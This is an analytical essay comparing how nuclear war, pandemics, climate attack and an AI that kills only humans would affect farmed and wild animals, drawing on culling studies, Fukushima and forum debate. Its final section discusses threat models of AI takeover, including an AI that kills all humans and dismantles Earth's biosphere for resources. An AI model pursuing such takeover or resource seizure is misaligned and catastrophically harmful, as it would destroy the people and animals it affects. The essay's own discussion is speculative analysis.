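The best measurements of what happens next come from research on killing flocks, because American farmers sometimes kill infected hens by switching off the ventilation. For *Evaluation of Ventilation Shutdown in a Multi-level Caged System* (2018), Eberle-Krish, Martin and colleagues sealed 144 caged laying hens in a room, turned off the fans and drained the drinking water. The air around the cages warmed from 23 to 39 °C in less than two and a half hours. Humidity rose to about 90 per cent, so the hens could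 no longer cool themselves by panting. A hen dies when her body reaches about 45 °C. Four hens were still alive when the researchers opened the room after three and three-quarter hours.

Heat probably killed these hens rather than lack of air. Carbon dioxide peaked at 3.7 per cent, compared with the 41 per cent the team used to kill hens in a separate trial. The researchers had taped up the gaps and warmed the surrounding room to imitate a well-insulated building. A real shed leaks more air, but it may also hold tens of thousands of birds, so it has less wall per bird through which heat can escape.

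The weather would make a large difference. In a simple model, the temperature in a shed without fans settles at

T_in = T_out + q/h

Here q is the heat that each bird gives to the air, and h is the heat that escapes per bird for each degree that the shed is warmer than the air outside. If q is 6 watts and h is 0.4 watts per degree, the shed ends up 15 °C warmer than the air outside. It would reach 45 °C on a 30 °C day and kill the hens, but only 15 °C on a 0 °C day, when they would live until they ran out of water. After a sudden extinction in January, poultry would therefore die sooner on Australian farms than on Canadian ones.

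RSPCA Australia's *What are the animal welfare issues with mass killing of farmed animals* adds the type of shed and the age, size and number of animals to the factors that affect how long death takes. It describes several hours of distress from heat and lack of oxygen. Broilers, chickens raised for meat, may die sooner than laying hens because they grow fast and give off more heat. European rules allow up to 42 kilograms of broilers per square metre, enough to produce roughly 350 watts of heat. Many sheds in the tropics have open sides, and a breeze might keep those birds alive longer.

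The evidence for pigs is weaker. *A Systematic Literature Review on Depopulation Methods for Swine* found no published experiment or field study of pigs dying from ventilation failure alone, although simulations and case reports show heat and humidity rising quickly. *A Case Study of Ventilation Shutdown with the Addition of High Temperature* (Baysinger, Senn and colleagues, 2021) found that young pigs took an average of 55 minutes to stop moving and making sound, and pigs near slaughter weight took 65. Workers had added heat and moisture to speed up the deaths, so pigs in an ordinary power failure would probably suffer for longer, and some would survive the heat.

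### Oxygen, water and feed

Farmed fish in crowded indoor tanks could die even faster than hens. If pumps stop adding oxygen to a tank, the time until the fish suffocate is roughly

t = (C₀ − C_min)/(B × r)

C₀ is the starting oxygen concentration in the water, C_min is the lowest concentration the fish can survive, B is the weight of fish per litre, and r is the oxygen a kilogram of fish uses in an hour. If the water starts with 10 milligrams of oxygen per litre, the fish need at least 3, each litre holds 60 grams of fish, and a kilogram of fish uses 300 milligrams an hour, the fish have about 23 minutes. In a pond with a hundredth as many fish per litre, they would have about 39 hours even if no new oxygen entered, and algae and the air would supply some. Salmon in sea cages get oxygen from the currents and could live for weeks or months without feed.

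Cattle depend less on fans because most live outdoors or in open-sided barns. A dairy cow in full milk may drink 100 litres of water a day and would probably die within about a week without water. Her udder would swell painfully once nobody milked her. Beef cattle on pasture with a stream could live for months, but those in feedlots, the crowded pens where cattle eat grain before slaughter, would have to break out to find food.

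According to the Merck Veterinary Manual, pigs may have seizures after one to five days with too little water, because salt builds up in the body and damages the brain. This can kill them. Dogs and cats shut in a house would also usually run out of water before starving. Some might find a toilet bowl or a dripping tap, or get out through a pet door, but a caged hamster could not. Laboratory mice and many zoo animals would be trapped too.

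If an AI kept the grid running, fans would keep turning and pumps would keep filling the drinkers. The animals would then live until the feed ran out, which would take a week or two on many farms. Hens can go a long time without food. American egg producers used to withhold feed for up to two weeks to make hens moult and start laying again, and most of the hens survived. Working electricity could therefore mean that animals die over weeks instead of hours, and an AI that maintained the power supply for its own machines could unintentionally increase suffering on farms.

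### Livestock abandoned at Fukushima

The Fukushima evacuation shows how many animals farmers can leave behind when they evacuate in a hurry. On 12 March 2011, the day after the earthquake, the government ordered people to leave the area within 20 kilometres of the nuclear plant. *Distribution of Artificial Radionuclides in Abandoned Cattle in the Evacuation Zone* (Fukuda, Kino and colleagues, 2013) reports that about 3,400 cows, 31,500 pigs and 630,000 chickens were left behind. Another official estimate, in The Japan Times' *Kan orders slaughter of all livestock in 20 km hot zone* (2011), differed slightly and included 100 horses.

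The veterinarian Shigeki Imamoto led a group into the zone on 15 April, five weeks after the evacuation. Otani reported in *Farm animals starving to death in 20-km evacuation zone* that Imamoto saw dairy cows that had starved to death in their barns and loose cattle that were thin but alive. People had evidently sneaked in to look after the animals at some farms.

Housing seems to have greatly affected which animals survived. *And what of the animals?*, a second-hand account from the American anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, describes a veterinarian's inspection that April. Almost all the chickens were dead, as were about 60 per cent of the dairy cows in barns. Most beef cattle had been outside grazing and were still alive. About 70 per cent of pigs in barns with automatic feeders had survived, but most pigs in other barns had died. It was early spring and the weather was cool, so the chickens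 and cows more likely died of thirst and hunger than of heat.

By May only about 1,300 cows and 200 pigs remained alive, and the chickens had probably all died, according to The Poultry Site's *Livestock Culling Starts Near Fukushima Plant* (2011). The count must have missed some animals, because Japan's farm ministry later reported that workers had caught about 2,430 loose cattle and 3,400 pigs by January 2014, though some of these were probably born after the accident. Even if all of them had been alive in May 2011, they would have been less than 1 per cent of the animals that farmers left behind, nearly all of which were chickens.

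On 12 May the government ordered the surviving livestock killed, with their owners' consent. Officials explained in a list of questions and answers that the animals would otherwise weaken and starve, since nobody could tend them inside the zone. Some farmers refused. By April 2014 officials had killed 1,692 abandoned cows, and 10 to 20 farmers were still keeping about 750 others, according to The Japan Times' *Fukushima completes culling of radioactive herd in hot zone* (2014).

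Pets had somewhat better prospects. Japan's environment ministry describes how owners had left them indoors, tied up outside or roaming, and how officials at first refused to let rescuers in. Later, people could take dogs and cats out of the zone after a check for radioactive contamination, while a ban on moving livestock continued, according to *Whole-Body Counter Evaluation of Internal Radioactive Cesium in Dogs and Cats*.

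The Fukushima evacuation probably understates the harm from sudden extinction, because some farmers had time to release their cattle and a few farmers came back with food. Still, some of the surviving animals did well without farmers. Between August and November 2011, Fukuda's team examined free-grazing cattle and found three calves born since the accident. For large livestock, being able to get out and graze apparently mattered more in the first months than any other preparation.

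### How a slow extinction would empty the farms

Farmers who knew a catastrophe was coming could slaughter their animals, release them or stop breeding more. Broilers usually live only six or seven weeks, so if hatcheries closed and slaughterhouses stayed open, nearly all broiler sheds would be empty within two months. Cattle herds would take longer to shrink, but a famine would give people a strong reason to eat them.

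Xia and colleagues' 2022 study of famine after nuclear war includes three possible responses. In one, people keep livestock as they do now. In another, they eat half the grain that would have fed livestock and give the animals the rest. In the harshest, they stop keeping livestock and farmed fish after the first year. The team assumed that pasture provides 46 per cent of livestock feed and crops 54 per cent, and that the output of meat, milk and eggs falls in proportion to the feed.

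People get more calories from eating grain than from feeding it to livestock, but eating it directly helps much less after a large war than after a small one because so little grain is left. After a 5 Tg soot injection, keeping livestock as usual leaves 8 per cent fewer food calories worldwide in the second year, while eating half the feed grain leaves nearly 14 per cent more. After 150 Tg, the loss is 81 per cent with livestock as usual and 77 per cent if people eat half the feed grain.

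The model counts food rather than animals, so it does not show how many cattle or pigs would die. It also leaves out the direct effects of cold on them. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* notes that the famine estimates assume that international food trade stops and people adapt very little. But a catastrophe that killed everyone would probably involve at least that much disorder, and people seem unlikely to keep feeding scarce grain to pigs for long.

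People made similar choices in past crises. After the 1815 eruption of Tambora caused a cold, dark summer the following year, New England farmers sold livestock they could no longer feed. During the siege of Paris in 1870–71, residents ate horses, dogs, cats and rats, and butchers sold meat from two zoo elephants. In a long famine, people would probably kill and eat many pets and zoo animals, but most of these animals would die faster than they would from thirst in a locked house or enclosure.

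Livestock could still suffer in a slow extinction, because feed can run out before slaughterhouses can kill all the animals. After the 2011 tsunami flooded feed mills on Japan's Pacific coast, farmers who depended on them faced a severe shortage, according to Japan's Reconstruction Agency. In 2020, COVID-19 outbreaks among workers closed American slaughterhouses, and farms became so crowded that producers killed large numbers of pigs and chickens on site, as *The Rise of Heatstroke as a Method of Depopulating Pigs and Poultry* describes. Baysinger's study covered about 243,000 pigs, judging by its figures, and all but 728 died without anyone having to kill them individually. People who had to kill their herds quickly might well use heat, which would also kill the animals if everyone abandoned them.

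### Culls of suspected carriers

If a disease were killing people, people would also kill animals that might carry it. In November 2020 the Danish government ordered the killing of every farmed mink in the country, about 15 million animals, after the coronavirus spread from people to mink and back. Scientists had found a mutated version from mink in 12 people and worried that vaccines might work less well against it. The government had no legal authority to order the killing of healthy mink outside the infected areas, but farmers had already killed many of them by the time this came out. Governments would probably hesitate less over their legal authority if the disease were deadlier.

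Poultry culls are larger. A 2015 outbreak of bird flu in the United States led to the destruction of 49.6 million birds, according to Eberle-Krish and colleagues. H5N1 reached American farms in February 2022, and by the end of 2025 the virus and culling had together killed at least 180 million more, according to US Department of Agriculture figures. The World Organisation for Animal Health puts worldwide losses from bird flu over the past two decades at more than 630 million birds. American rules require every bird on an infected farm to be killed, ideally within 48 hours.

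These culls mostly protect other flocks and the poultry trade, so they may be a poor guide to what people would do if a disease threatened them directly. But they show that governments can kill animals on this scale while society is working normally. In a pandemic that killed most people, culls might begin on a much larger scale and then stop as veterinarians and farm workers fell ill, leaving the remaining animals shut in.

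The same fear could also lead people to kill wild animals. During yellow fever outbreaks in Brazil, people have killed monkeys because they wrongly believed the monkeys were infecting them, when mosquitoes spread the virus. Culling a scarce primate could do more lasting harm to its species than killing far more chickens would do to theirs, while doing little to protect anyone.

### Hungry people and wild mammals

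Most of the evidence on how wildlife fares when order breaks down comes from war. In *Warfare and wildlife declines in Africa's protected areas* (2018), Joshua Daskin and Robert Pringle compiled trends for 253 populations of large plant-eating mammals in 126 African reserves between 1946 and 2010. Armed conflict had occurred in 71 per cent of the continent's protected areas. The frequency of conflict predicted whether animal numbers fell better than any other factor the researchers tested.

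Wildlife populations were stable in peacetime, but they tended to shrink even where there was fighting in only one year out of every 20 to 50. Where conflict was frequent, nearly all populations declined. The number of people killed in the fighting made no clear difference. This fits the idea that wildlife suffers mainly because patrols stop, guns spread and people need meat, rather than because of the battles themselves. Few populations disappeared, though, so many could have recovered after the fighting.

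Some reserves lost far more than the average. During Mozambique's civil war, from 1977 to 1992, soldiers and other hunters killed animals in Gorongosa National Park for meat and ivory. *War-induced collapse and asymmetric recovery of large-mammal populations* (Stalmans, Massad and colleagues, 2019) compared aerial counts before and after the war and found that the populations of large plant-eaters had fallen by more than 90 per cent. Before the war, elephants, hippos and buffalo made up 89 per cent of the total weight of large plant-eaters. By 2018 that total had largely recovered, but those three species accounted for only 23 per cent of it, and waterbuck, a medium-sized antelope, had become the most common large animal.

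A global famine could be worse than these wars because nobody could bring in food from elsewhere. Wild mammals would provide very little food for so many people. If people shared out all 22 million tonnes of wild land mammals, each of 8 billion people would have

22 billion kg / 8 billion people = 2.75 kg

The estimate's uncertainty range is 1.6 to 4.8 kilograms. Excluding species that weigh under a kilogram, which make up a fifth of the total, leaves 2.2 kilograms per person. If half of that is edible and a kilogram of meat contains 1,500 calories, the world's larger wild land mammals would supply each person with about 1,650 calories, which is less than one day's food.

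Hunting could quickly deplete large mammals even if game made up only a small part of people's diets. If everyone took just 10 grams of live weight a day, or roughly 5 grams of meat, they would remove 80,000 tonnes a day. At that rate, the larger land mammals would be gone in about seven months, ignoring births and assuming that people could catch them all. In practice they could not, because most people live in or near cities, far from much of the wildlife, fuel and ammunition would run short, and the last animals in an area are the hardest to find. The calculation is therefore a guide to how quickly hunting could exhaust accessible places, not a prediction that every large mammal would go extinct.

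The number of hungry people matters as much as how long they live. If only 80 million people remained, each taking the same 10 grams, they would need about 60 years to remove the same weight of animals, and many species could breed fast enough to replace the losses. A famine that killed most people in its second year would therefore put the greatest pressure on wildlife early on. Small groups of survivors could still wipe out animals on an island or in a valley where they took refuge.

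Livestock would delay some of this hunting. Farmed mammals amount to about 79 kilograms of live weight per person, enough to feed everyone for roughly six weeks if people ate nothing else, or to supply about a year's meat at present rates. Once the herds were gone, people would have more reason to hunt deer and antelope. Grain and other stored food could also delay hunting, since the world's reserves would last about three-quarters of a year, according to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*. Hunting might therefore peak after the first year of a nuclear winter, when wild animals would already be starving.

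### Fisheries after nuclear war

Fish provide much more food than wild mammals, and many live too deep or too far from port to catch cheaply. In *Marine wild-capture fisheries after nuclear war* (2020), Kim Scherrer and colleagues combined a climate model with a model of fish and fishing fleets to simulate six wars. They varied the demand for fish and how easily boats could get to sea.

In the model, a war between the United States and Russia reduced the weight of fish by about 18 per cent and the catch by about 29 per cent if fishing continued as usual. The darkness and cold alone would therefore leave most of the fish alive. But hungry people would be willing to pay far more for fish. When demand rose sharply and stocks were already overfished, the catch grew by at most 30 per cent for a year or two, then fell by as much as 70 per cent because fleets had caught fish faster than they could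 breed.

If countries managed fisheries better and let stocks recover before the war, the extra catch in the first years afterwards could replace about 43 per cent of the world's animal protein production, plus or minus 35 percentage points. For the fish, this might only mean more deaths in nets during the famine, although larger stocks would also leave more survivors to breed.

Fishing could instead collapse early if ports burned or fuel ran out. Fish would then face the dark and cold without the extra fishing, and coastal people would starve sooner. Fishing would also collapse early if a disease killed people quickly. Scherrer's team did not model human extinction, but their results suggest that a nuclear war would be worst for fish if it left many people alive, hungry and able to run boats.

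### The four routes compared

How quickly people died would vary within each route as well as between routes. An attack on the climate could kill people through a famine lasting a few years if harvests failed before the heat became fatal. An AI that already controlled the world might take decades to kill everyone with a targeted weapon, and people could then keep farming and hunting almost to the end. The table gives the most likely pattern for each route, inferred from the evidence above.

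| Route | Likely length of human dying | Fate of kept animals | Hunting and fishing pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war and winter | minutes to weeks near the targets, then months to several years of famine | burn near the cities; elsewhere people eat most of them, and others starve or freeze | very high for the first year or two, then lower as people die and fuel runs out |
| Pathogen that infects many species | weeks to months, longer in isolated communities | some die of the disease or in culls; those still confined die of heat, thirst or hunger | low if most people die quickly, but high around groups of survivors |
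| Deliberate damage to climate and ecosystems | years to decades | herds shrink as harvests fail; people eat most of the rest, and heat kills others | high for a long time, wherever people can still live |
| Killing humans alone | hours to months, if the attacker is in a hurry | most confined animals die within hours to weeks; cattle on pasture often survive the first months | almost none after a quick attack |

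## How the ranking of routes depends on what is counted and for how long

The ranking of the four routes changes with the measure of harm. Heating the planet would probably drive the most species extinct, but because it works slowly, it might kill fewer wild animals in its first year than a nuclear winter would.

The table compares the routes on the four measures. Published estimates exist for parts of the species column. The other cells are inferences from the evidence on each route, and several give only limits. Excess deaths are counted among the roughly 130 billion wild land mammals and birds, while animal-years are counted only for the 50 billion wild birds.

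| Route | Excess deaths in the first year | Suffering while dying | Species lost | Animal-years lost in the first century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war and winter | unknown, at most about 65 billion | days to months of cold and hunger on every continent | 40–50%, perhaps up to 75% | 0.1–2.3 trillion |
| Pathogen that infects many species | 0–65 billion | days to weeks of illness; number of victims unknown | from a few apes to an unknown share | 0–5 trillion |
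| Deliberate damage to climate and ecosystems | unknown, probably low at first | from hours of heatstroke to years of repeated hunger | over 60%, up to 97% of four-limbed land animals | 1–5 trillion |
| Killing humans alone | about zero, or fewer deaths than usual | little in the wild; hours to weeks for most kept animals | few, mostly protected island species | unknown, possibly a gain |

The limit of 65 billion assumes that half of these mammals and birds would have died within the year anyway, so killing all of them would add only the other half. For nuclear winter, the low figure for animal-years assumes that half the birds die and numbers recover in ten years, while the high figure assumes that nine-tenths die and recovery takes a century. For climate, the low figure assumes that a fifth of birds are missing on average, and the high figure assumes that all of them are missing for the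 whole period.

The species figures for heat are less certain than they look. Kaiho found that land vertebrates lost more species than sea animals in past warm crises, but *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* reports that risk rose steeply at sea while losses on land were milder and more variable. An attack on the climate would also hit land animals that, according to the same paper, are now more vulnerable because people have broken up their habitat and hunted them.

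If kept animals are included, a quick human extinction lowers the number of animal deaths in the first year, however badly the animals die. *What AI could mean for animals* counts 40 billion farmed land animals, along with 125 billion farmed fish and 230 billion shrimps. Farmers slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year. If everyone died tomorrow, the 40 billion would die once and nobody would breed replacements, so excess deaths among farmed land animals in the first year would be about minus 40 billion.

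The same event looks terrible when measured by suffering while dying. Suppose half of all wild birds starve in a nuclear winter, each over five days. That makes 125 billion bird-days. If farmed land animals take an average of three days to die in abandoned sheds, that makes 120 billion animal-days. Both durations are guesses, and starving mammals would add to the nuclear winter's total. Still, a route that leaves wild animals unharmed could cause a comparable amount of painful dying, all of it among animals that people had confined.

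### When insects count

The routes also change places according to how much an insect matters. Let w be the weight of one insect compared with one vertebrate. The harm is then

H = V + wI

where V is the number of vertebrates missing and I the number of insects missing. *What AI could mean for animals* puts wild vertebrates, most of which are fish, at about 10¹⁵. There may be up to 5 × 10¹⁷ soil insects, or 500 for every vertebrate.

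Nobody has estimated what share of each group would be missing under each route, so the shares below are invented. They are averages over the worst ten years of each route, and negative numbers are gains. The insect shares for heat and cold loosely follow the fossil record. Insects lost about a third of their families in the end-Permian heat, but Kaiho reports that they lost only 8 per cent after the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, when land vertebrates lost 38 per cent. These figures suggest that insects withstand a dark, cold decade better than lasting heat, although losing families is not the same as losing individuals.

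| Route | Vertebrates missing | Insects missing | Harm if insects don't count | Harm if w = 1/500 | Harm if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease of vertebrates | 50% | 0% | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Extreme heat | 40% | 25% | 400 | 650 | 125,400 |
| Nuclear winter | 30% | 5% | 300 | 350 | 25,300 |
| Killing humans alone | −5% | −5% | −50 | −100 | −25,050 |

Harm is measured in trillions of vertebrates or their equivalent. If insects don't count, the disease does the most harm. Heat does more harm than the disease if an insect counts for more than 1/1,250 of a vertebrate, and nuclear winter does more than the disease if an insect counts for more than 1/125. If an insect counts as much as a vertebrate, the harm from the disease is very small compared with the harm from either of the others.

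Even that may overstate the disease's harm, because birds, bats and frogs eat insects. If their deaths left 1 per cent more insects alive, there would be 5,000 trillion more insects, ten times the number of vertebrates lost. A person who gave insects full weight and thought their lives worth living would then have to consider the disease a net benefit.

The 5 per cent gain from killing humans alone comes from Brian Tomasik, who writes about wild animal suffering. According to *Human extinction’s impact on non-human animals remains largely underexplored*, he suggests very cautiously that people may have reduced wild animal numbers by 5 or 10 per cent. With 10¹⁸ sentient animals alive at a time, 5 per cent is 50 million billion, more than a million times the number of farmed land animals. But JoA doubts that wild numbers would necessarily rise, partly because other writers expect large animals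 to become more common in a world without people, and the same amount of food supports fewer large animals than small ones.

When one group is hundreds or thousands of times larger than another, only a very steep discount changes which group matters most. This also applies to comparisons between animals and people. Abraham Rowe's *Should Longtermists Mostly Think About Animals?* (2020) applied commonly used discounts to animal populations and found that animals still overwhelmingly dominated total welfare. Rowe offered the figures as a demonstration, not as exact estimates.

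### Numbers recover long before species do

Over a longer period, the speed of recovery matters more than the first losses. If a population grows by a fraction g each year, the time it takes to climb from N₁ back to N₀ is

t = ln(N₀/N₁) / ln(1 + g)

A population cut to 1 per cent of its former size takes about 94 years to recover if it grows by 5 per cent a year, which is a good rate for a large, slow-breeding mammal. Mice that double their numbers every year take less than seven years. Real populations grow more slowly as food runs short, and none can grow until their food plants or prey return, but most surviving animals could fill their habitat again within a few centuries of conditions becoming normal.

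New species take far longer to appear. In 2000 James Kirchner and Anne Weil found that the appearance of new groups in the fossil record peaked about 10 million years after extinctions did. Zhong-Qiang Chen and Michael Benton concluded in 2012 that complex ecosystems took 8 to 9 million years to return after the end-Permian extinction. At the site of the impact that killed the dinosaurs, sea life was abundant again long before its diversity recovered. Christopher Lowery and colleagues found that small sea creatures were living in the crater within years and that a productive ecosystem had formed within 30,000 years.

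After a few centuries, counting species lost and counting animal-years can lead to opposite conclusions about how bad the same disaster was. If one species of finch dies out and another takes over its seeds and nest sites, the world has lost a species for ever but perhaps hardly any finch-years. If a nuclear winter ended 40 per cent of species, the loss of species would still be immense a million years later, but the loss of animal-years would be confined to a brief period at the start.

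If nine-tenths of wild birds were lost and their numbers recovered steadily over a century, the total loss would be 2.25 trillion bird-years. A permanent loss of 1 per cent of birds would remove half a billion bird-years every year, so its total would equal that of the temporary loss after 4,500 years. In Kaiho's model of the far future, animals survive on land for about another 900 million years, until the brightening sun and volcanic warming kill them.

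Whether a route can have a permanent effect depends on whether its cause goes away. The smoke of a nuclear winter clears in about a decade. One of Kaiho's scenarios includes a full-scale nuclear war that eliminates a fifth of four-limbed land animal families, a tenth of marine families and a twentieth of insect families, after which diversity recovers completely. Kaiho assumes full recovery for events in the next few hundred million years, which weakens the scenario as evidence, but full recovery did follow past mass extinctions, including much larger ones.

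Most diseases also do less harm as hosts evolve resistance. A mirror bacterium that lived in soil and water might remain as harmful, although animals and plants would have a very long time to adapt to it. Extreme heat could prevent recovery for many thousands of years, but not permanently. Only an AI that kept the planet hot, or kept taking its land, water and sunlight, could hold animal numbers down indefinitely. If only humans were killed, animals would have almost nothing to recover from, though species that died out for lack of human protection would not return.

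### Harm or relief

Losing animal-years is a harm only if those years would have been good. In a 2023 Forum post on wild animals and AI doom, utilistrutil builds a model on this premise. The result depends on whether wild animals have good lives without humans, whether surviving humans would make those lives better or worse, whether the lives would then be good overall, and whether doom also kills the animals. The model leaves out farmed animals because utilistrutil thinks wild animals determine how good the world is.

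Some combinations are impossible. For example, wild lives that are already good can't end up bad if humans improve them. That leaves twelve cases, and doom is good for wild animals in six of them. In the case utilistrutil calls "Shepherdless Sheep", humans would have helped wild animals, so the disappearance of humans is a loss for the animals. In "Animal Liberation", humans make wild lives worse, and the animals live contentedly once humans are gone. In "Misery Putter-Outer", wild lives stay bad with humans around, and doom ends those lives.

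The model's logic fits into two lines. Let g₀ be the total welfare of wild animals without humans and g₁ their welfare with humans, each positive if lives are good on balance. If doom spares the animals, it changes their welfare by g₀ − g₁. If doom kills them, it changes their welfare by 0 − g₁. Subtracting one from the other, the effect of killing the animals as well as the humans is

(0 − g₁) − (g₀ − g₁) = −g₀

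To compare routes to human extinction, one only has to know whether wild animals' lives are good in a world without people. Judging whether extinction itself is good for animals also requires guessing how people would have treated them, but that guess doesn't affect the ranking of routes.

Suppose g₀ is −2 and g₁ is −1, so that wild animals' lives are bad and humans would have made them somewhat less bad. A route that spares wild animals then scores −1, and a route that kills them all scores +1. If g₀ is +2 and g₁ is +1, the scores are reversed, even though the routes themselves are the same.

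People who think wild lives are mostly bad point to hunger, disease, parasites and predators, and to the many species in which most young die soon after birth. Those who think wild lives are mostly good reply that animals spend much of their time feeding, resting and getting what they want, and that a quick death may take up little of a life. Researchers have no accepted way to weigh the good and bad experiences in a herring's day, let alone a beetle's. One could also reasonably think the answer differs between an elephant and a newly hatched cod.

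The model treats the survival of wild animals as all or nothing, so it fits only the extreme cases. If a share k of them is permanently missing, the change in welfare is (1 − k)g₀ − g₁, assuming that the survivors live as well as before. After a nuclear winter, k would start high and fall towards zero. The long-run change in welfare would then be the same as after a germ that killed only humans.

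### When the pain of dying matters

utilistrutil leaves out the pain of the catastrophe itself. It isn't clear that these deaths would hurt more than the deaths the animals would have had anyway, and utilistrutil thinks any extra pain would be negligible beside the long run.

A rough test supports this for long periods. Suppose that an animal takes d days to die and that each of those days is P times as bad as an ordinary wild day is good or bad. If the catastrophe also changes the welfare of later animals in its place by Δ ordinary days' worth each day, the later effect overtakes the dying after

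T* = dP / |Δ|

If starvation lasts 20 days, each 100 times as intense as an ordinary day, and the lasting change (Δ) is 1, T* is 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. If the lasting change is a hundredth as large, T* is about 550 years, which is still short compared with hundreds of millions of years.

But Δ can be zero, which makes T* infinite. Nuclear winter and a germ that killed only humans would lead to much the same world after a few centuries, or after some millions of years if we count species. Nearly all of the long run therefore cancels out when we compare the two. They differ mainly in the animal deaths and the years of reduced populations, so utilistrutil's assumption fails for this pair.

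It also fails if the animals have little future to compare, as they would if an AI soon destroyed them anyway. It fails, too, for people who don't add up welfare over time this way. A painist, who judges by the worst experience of any one animal, can't let millions of mild days outweigh one pig's death in a hot shed. Someone who has no idea whether wild lives are good or bad might think Δ equally likely to be positive or negative. Its expected value would then be about zero, and the pain would be the only part of the calculation with a known sign.

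### Room for another intelligent species

The long-run outcome depends partly on whether another species would ever build a civilisation. Harling argues that sparing other species leaves a better chance of intelligence evolving again, so a route's effect on animals matters even to people who care mainly about civilisation.

He compares a germ that kills only humans with a giant asteroid, using made-up numbers. The germ has a 1 per cent chance of happening within a century and the asteroid 0.01 per cent, so by human deaths alone the germ deserves a hundred times as much concern. But he supposes that intelligence would fail to return 70 per cent of the time after the germ and 95 per cent of the time after the asteroid. The chances of losing intelligent life for good are then 0.7 per cent and 0.0095 per cent, so the ratio falls from 100 to about 74. He also suggests intelligence might need 1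 million years to return after the germ and 100 million after the asteroid. The Earth may stay habitable for another 600 million years.

Carl Shulman had challenged Harling on how easily an asteroid could wipe out humanity, but he found this part fairly plausible. He wrote that chimpanzees share an ancestor with humans from only millions of years ago and would be well placed to follow the same course. A disease that also killed apes would prevent this, though monkeys might follow the same course more slowly. Another commenter doubted that a new intelligent species would appear before the sun made the Earth uninhabitable, since ours took billions of years to evolve and intelligence isn't necessary for survival.

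Another objection is that a later intelligent species might have worse values than ours. Let p be the chance that intelligence returns and v the value of what it does, with humanity's future set at 1. The loss from human extinction is then 1 − pv. Suppose p is 0.30 after the germ and 0.05 after the asteroid. If v is 1, the loss is 0.70 for the germ and 0.95 for the asteroid. If v is 0.1, the losses are nearly equal, at 0.97 and 0.995. If v is −1, they are 1.30 and 1.05, so the germ becomes the worse route even though it spares animals.

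Harling replied that he saw no reason to expect the newcomers' values to differ between catastrophes, so they shouldn't affect the comparison. That isn't quite right, because v multiplies a different p in each case. For animals, v also depends on what the new species would eat. JoA raises the possibility that it would farm other animals or invent technology that made suffering more intense. In that case, a pathogen that harmed no wild animals could still lead to factory farming again millions of years later.

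### Whether an AI would leave any animals alive

These long comparisons all assume that animals outlive humans by more than a few years. In *Poll* (2025), JoA, posting as Jo_🔸, asked Forum users whether the next existential catastrophe was more likely than not to wipe out all animal sentience on Earth. The question left aside whether sentience might evolve again. JoA expected a slight majority to disagree, but had noticed in conversation that people who thought AI doom was more likely than not tended to expect animals to die too.

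The Forum user Michael Dickens agreed with the statement. He thought an existential catastrophe would be about 90 per cent likely to come from AI, and an AI that killed all humans would be about 80 per cent likely to kill all sentient animals. Multiplying these figures gives 72 per cent. He wrote that animals are less likely than people to get in an AI's way, but they are made of atoms it could use. He lowered his estimate a little when David Denkenberger pointed out that an AI might take power from humans without killing them, which would probably leave many animals alive.

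The user tylermjohn thought the outcome for animals depended on whether the catastrophe involved a powerful optimiser, a system that pursues one goal as far as it can. The user expected at least deep-sea animals to survive a catastrophe without such a system. But if there were one, the Earth would be worth taking apart for computing materials, and the most efficient way to mine it would probably not be careful.

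GavinRuneblade replied, in effect, that even a ruthless optimiser would consider how much it gained for its effort. The Moon and the asteroids hold far more material than Pitcairn Island or the remotest parts of the ocean, so the AI would nearly always have something better to harvest than those places. He put the probability of losing all animal sentience below 50 per cent, but the probability of losing more than 98 per cent of it above 50 per cent. Another user, akash, compared animals to ants under a building site. Animals would suffer where the AI built, but it would have no reason to hunt them down elsewhere, and some arthropods would probably survive even if most ecosystems collapsed.

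These are the opinions of a few people who chose to comment, and Dickens did not derive his 80 per cent from a model. The dispute is partly about how much the Earth is worth to an AI that can reach the rest of the solar system. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky calculates that the Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sun's light. An AI that surrounded the sun with solar collectors would lose only that fraction of the sunlight by leaving a gap for the Earth. He compares this to asking a man with $170 billion for $77, and expects the answer to be no.

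The same number can support the opposite view, since even a very slight preference for living things would be enough for an AI to give up so few resources. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* guesses that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, but also warns that developing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* lists ways industrial growth could do this, such as boiling the oceans or taking the biosphere apart for energy and materials.

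An AI would give up little by sparing the Earth, but this gives animals less hope if humans are already dead. An AI with even a slight wish to keep people alive would have to preserve air, water and a bearable climate, which would also benefit many animals. An AI that had killed everyone would either have lacked that wish or have had it overridden. Animals would then depend on the AI valuing them for their own sake or having better places to build than Earth.

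If the AI later consumes the biosphere, the route to human extinction affects animals only until then. Suppose it starts 30 years after the last human dies and finishes quickly. Any route could deprive wild birds of at most 1.5 trillion bird-years in that time, which is the whole population living for the whole interval. A germ that spared birds would let them live those years, while an immediate nuclear winter would eliminate many of those years. Species that survived the attack on humans would disappear when the AI consumed the biosphere, so the species column of the table would be the same for every route. The time animals spent dying could then be a large part of the difference between the routes.

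The long run still matters to someone who reasons by expected value, even if the chance of later consumption is high. On Dickens's first estimate, sentient animals would remain in one in five worlds where an AI killed all humans. If they lasted 500 million years in those worlds, the average across all worlds where an AI killed all humans would be 100 million years, far more than any 30-year interval.
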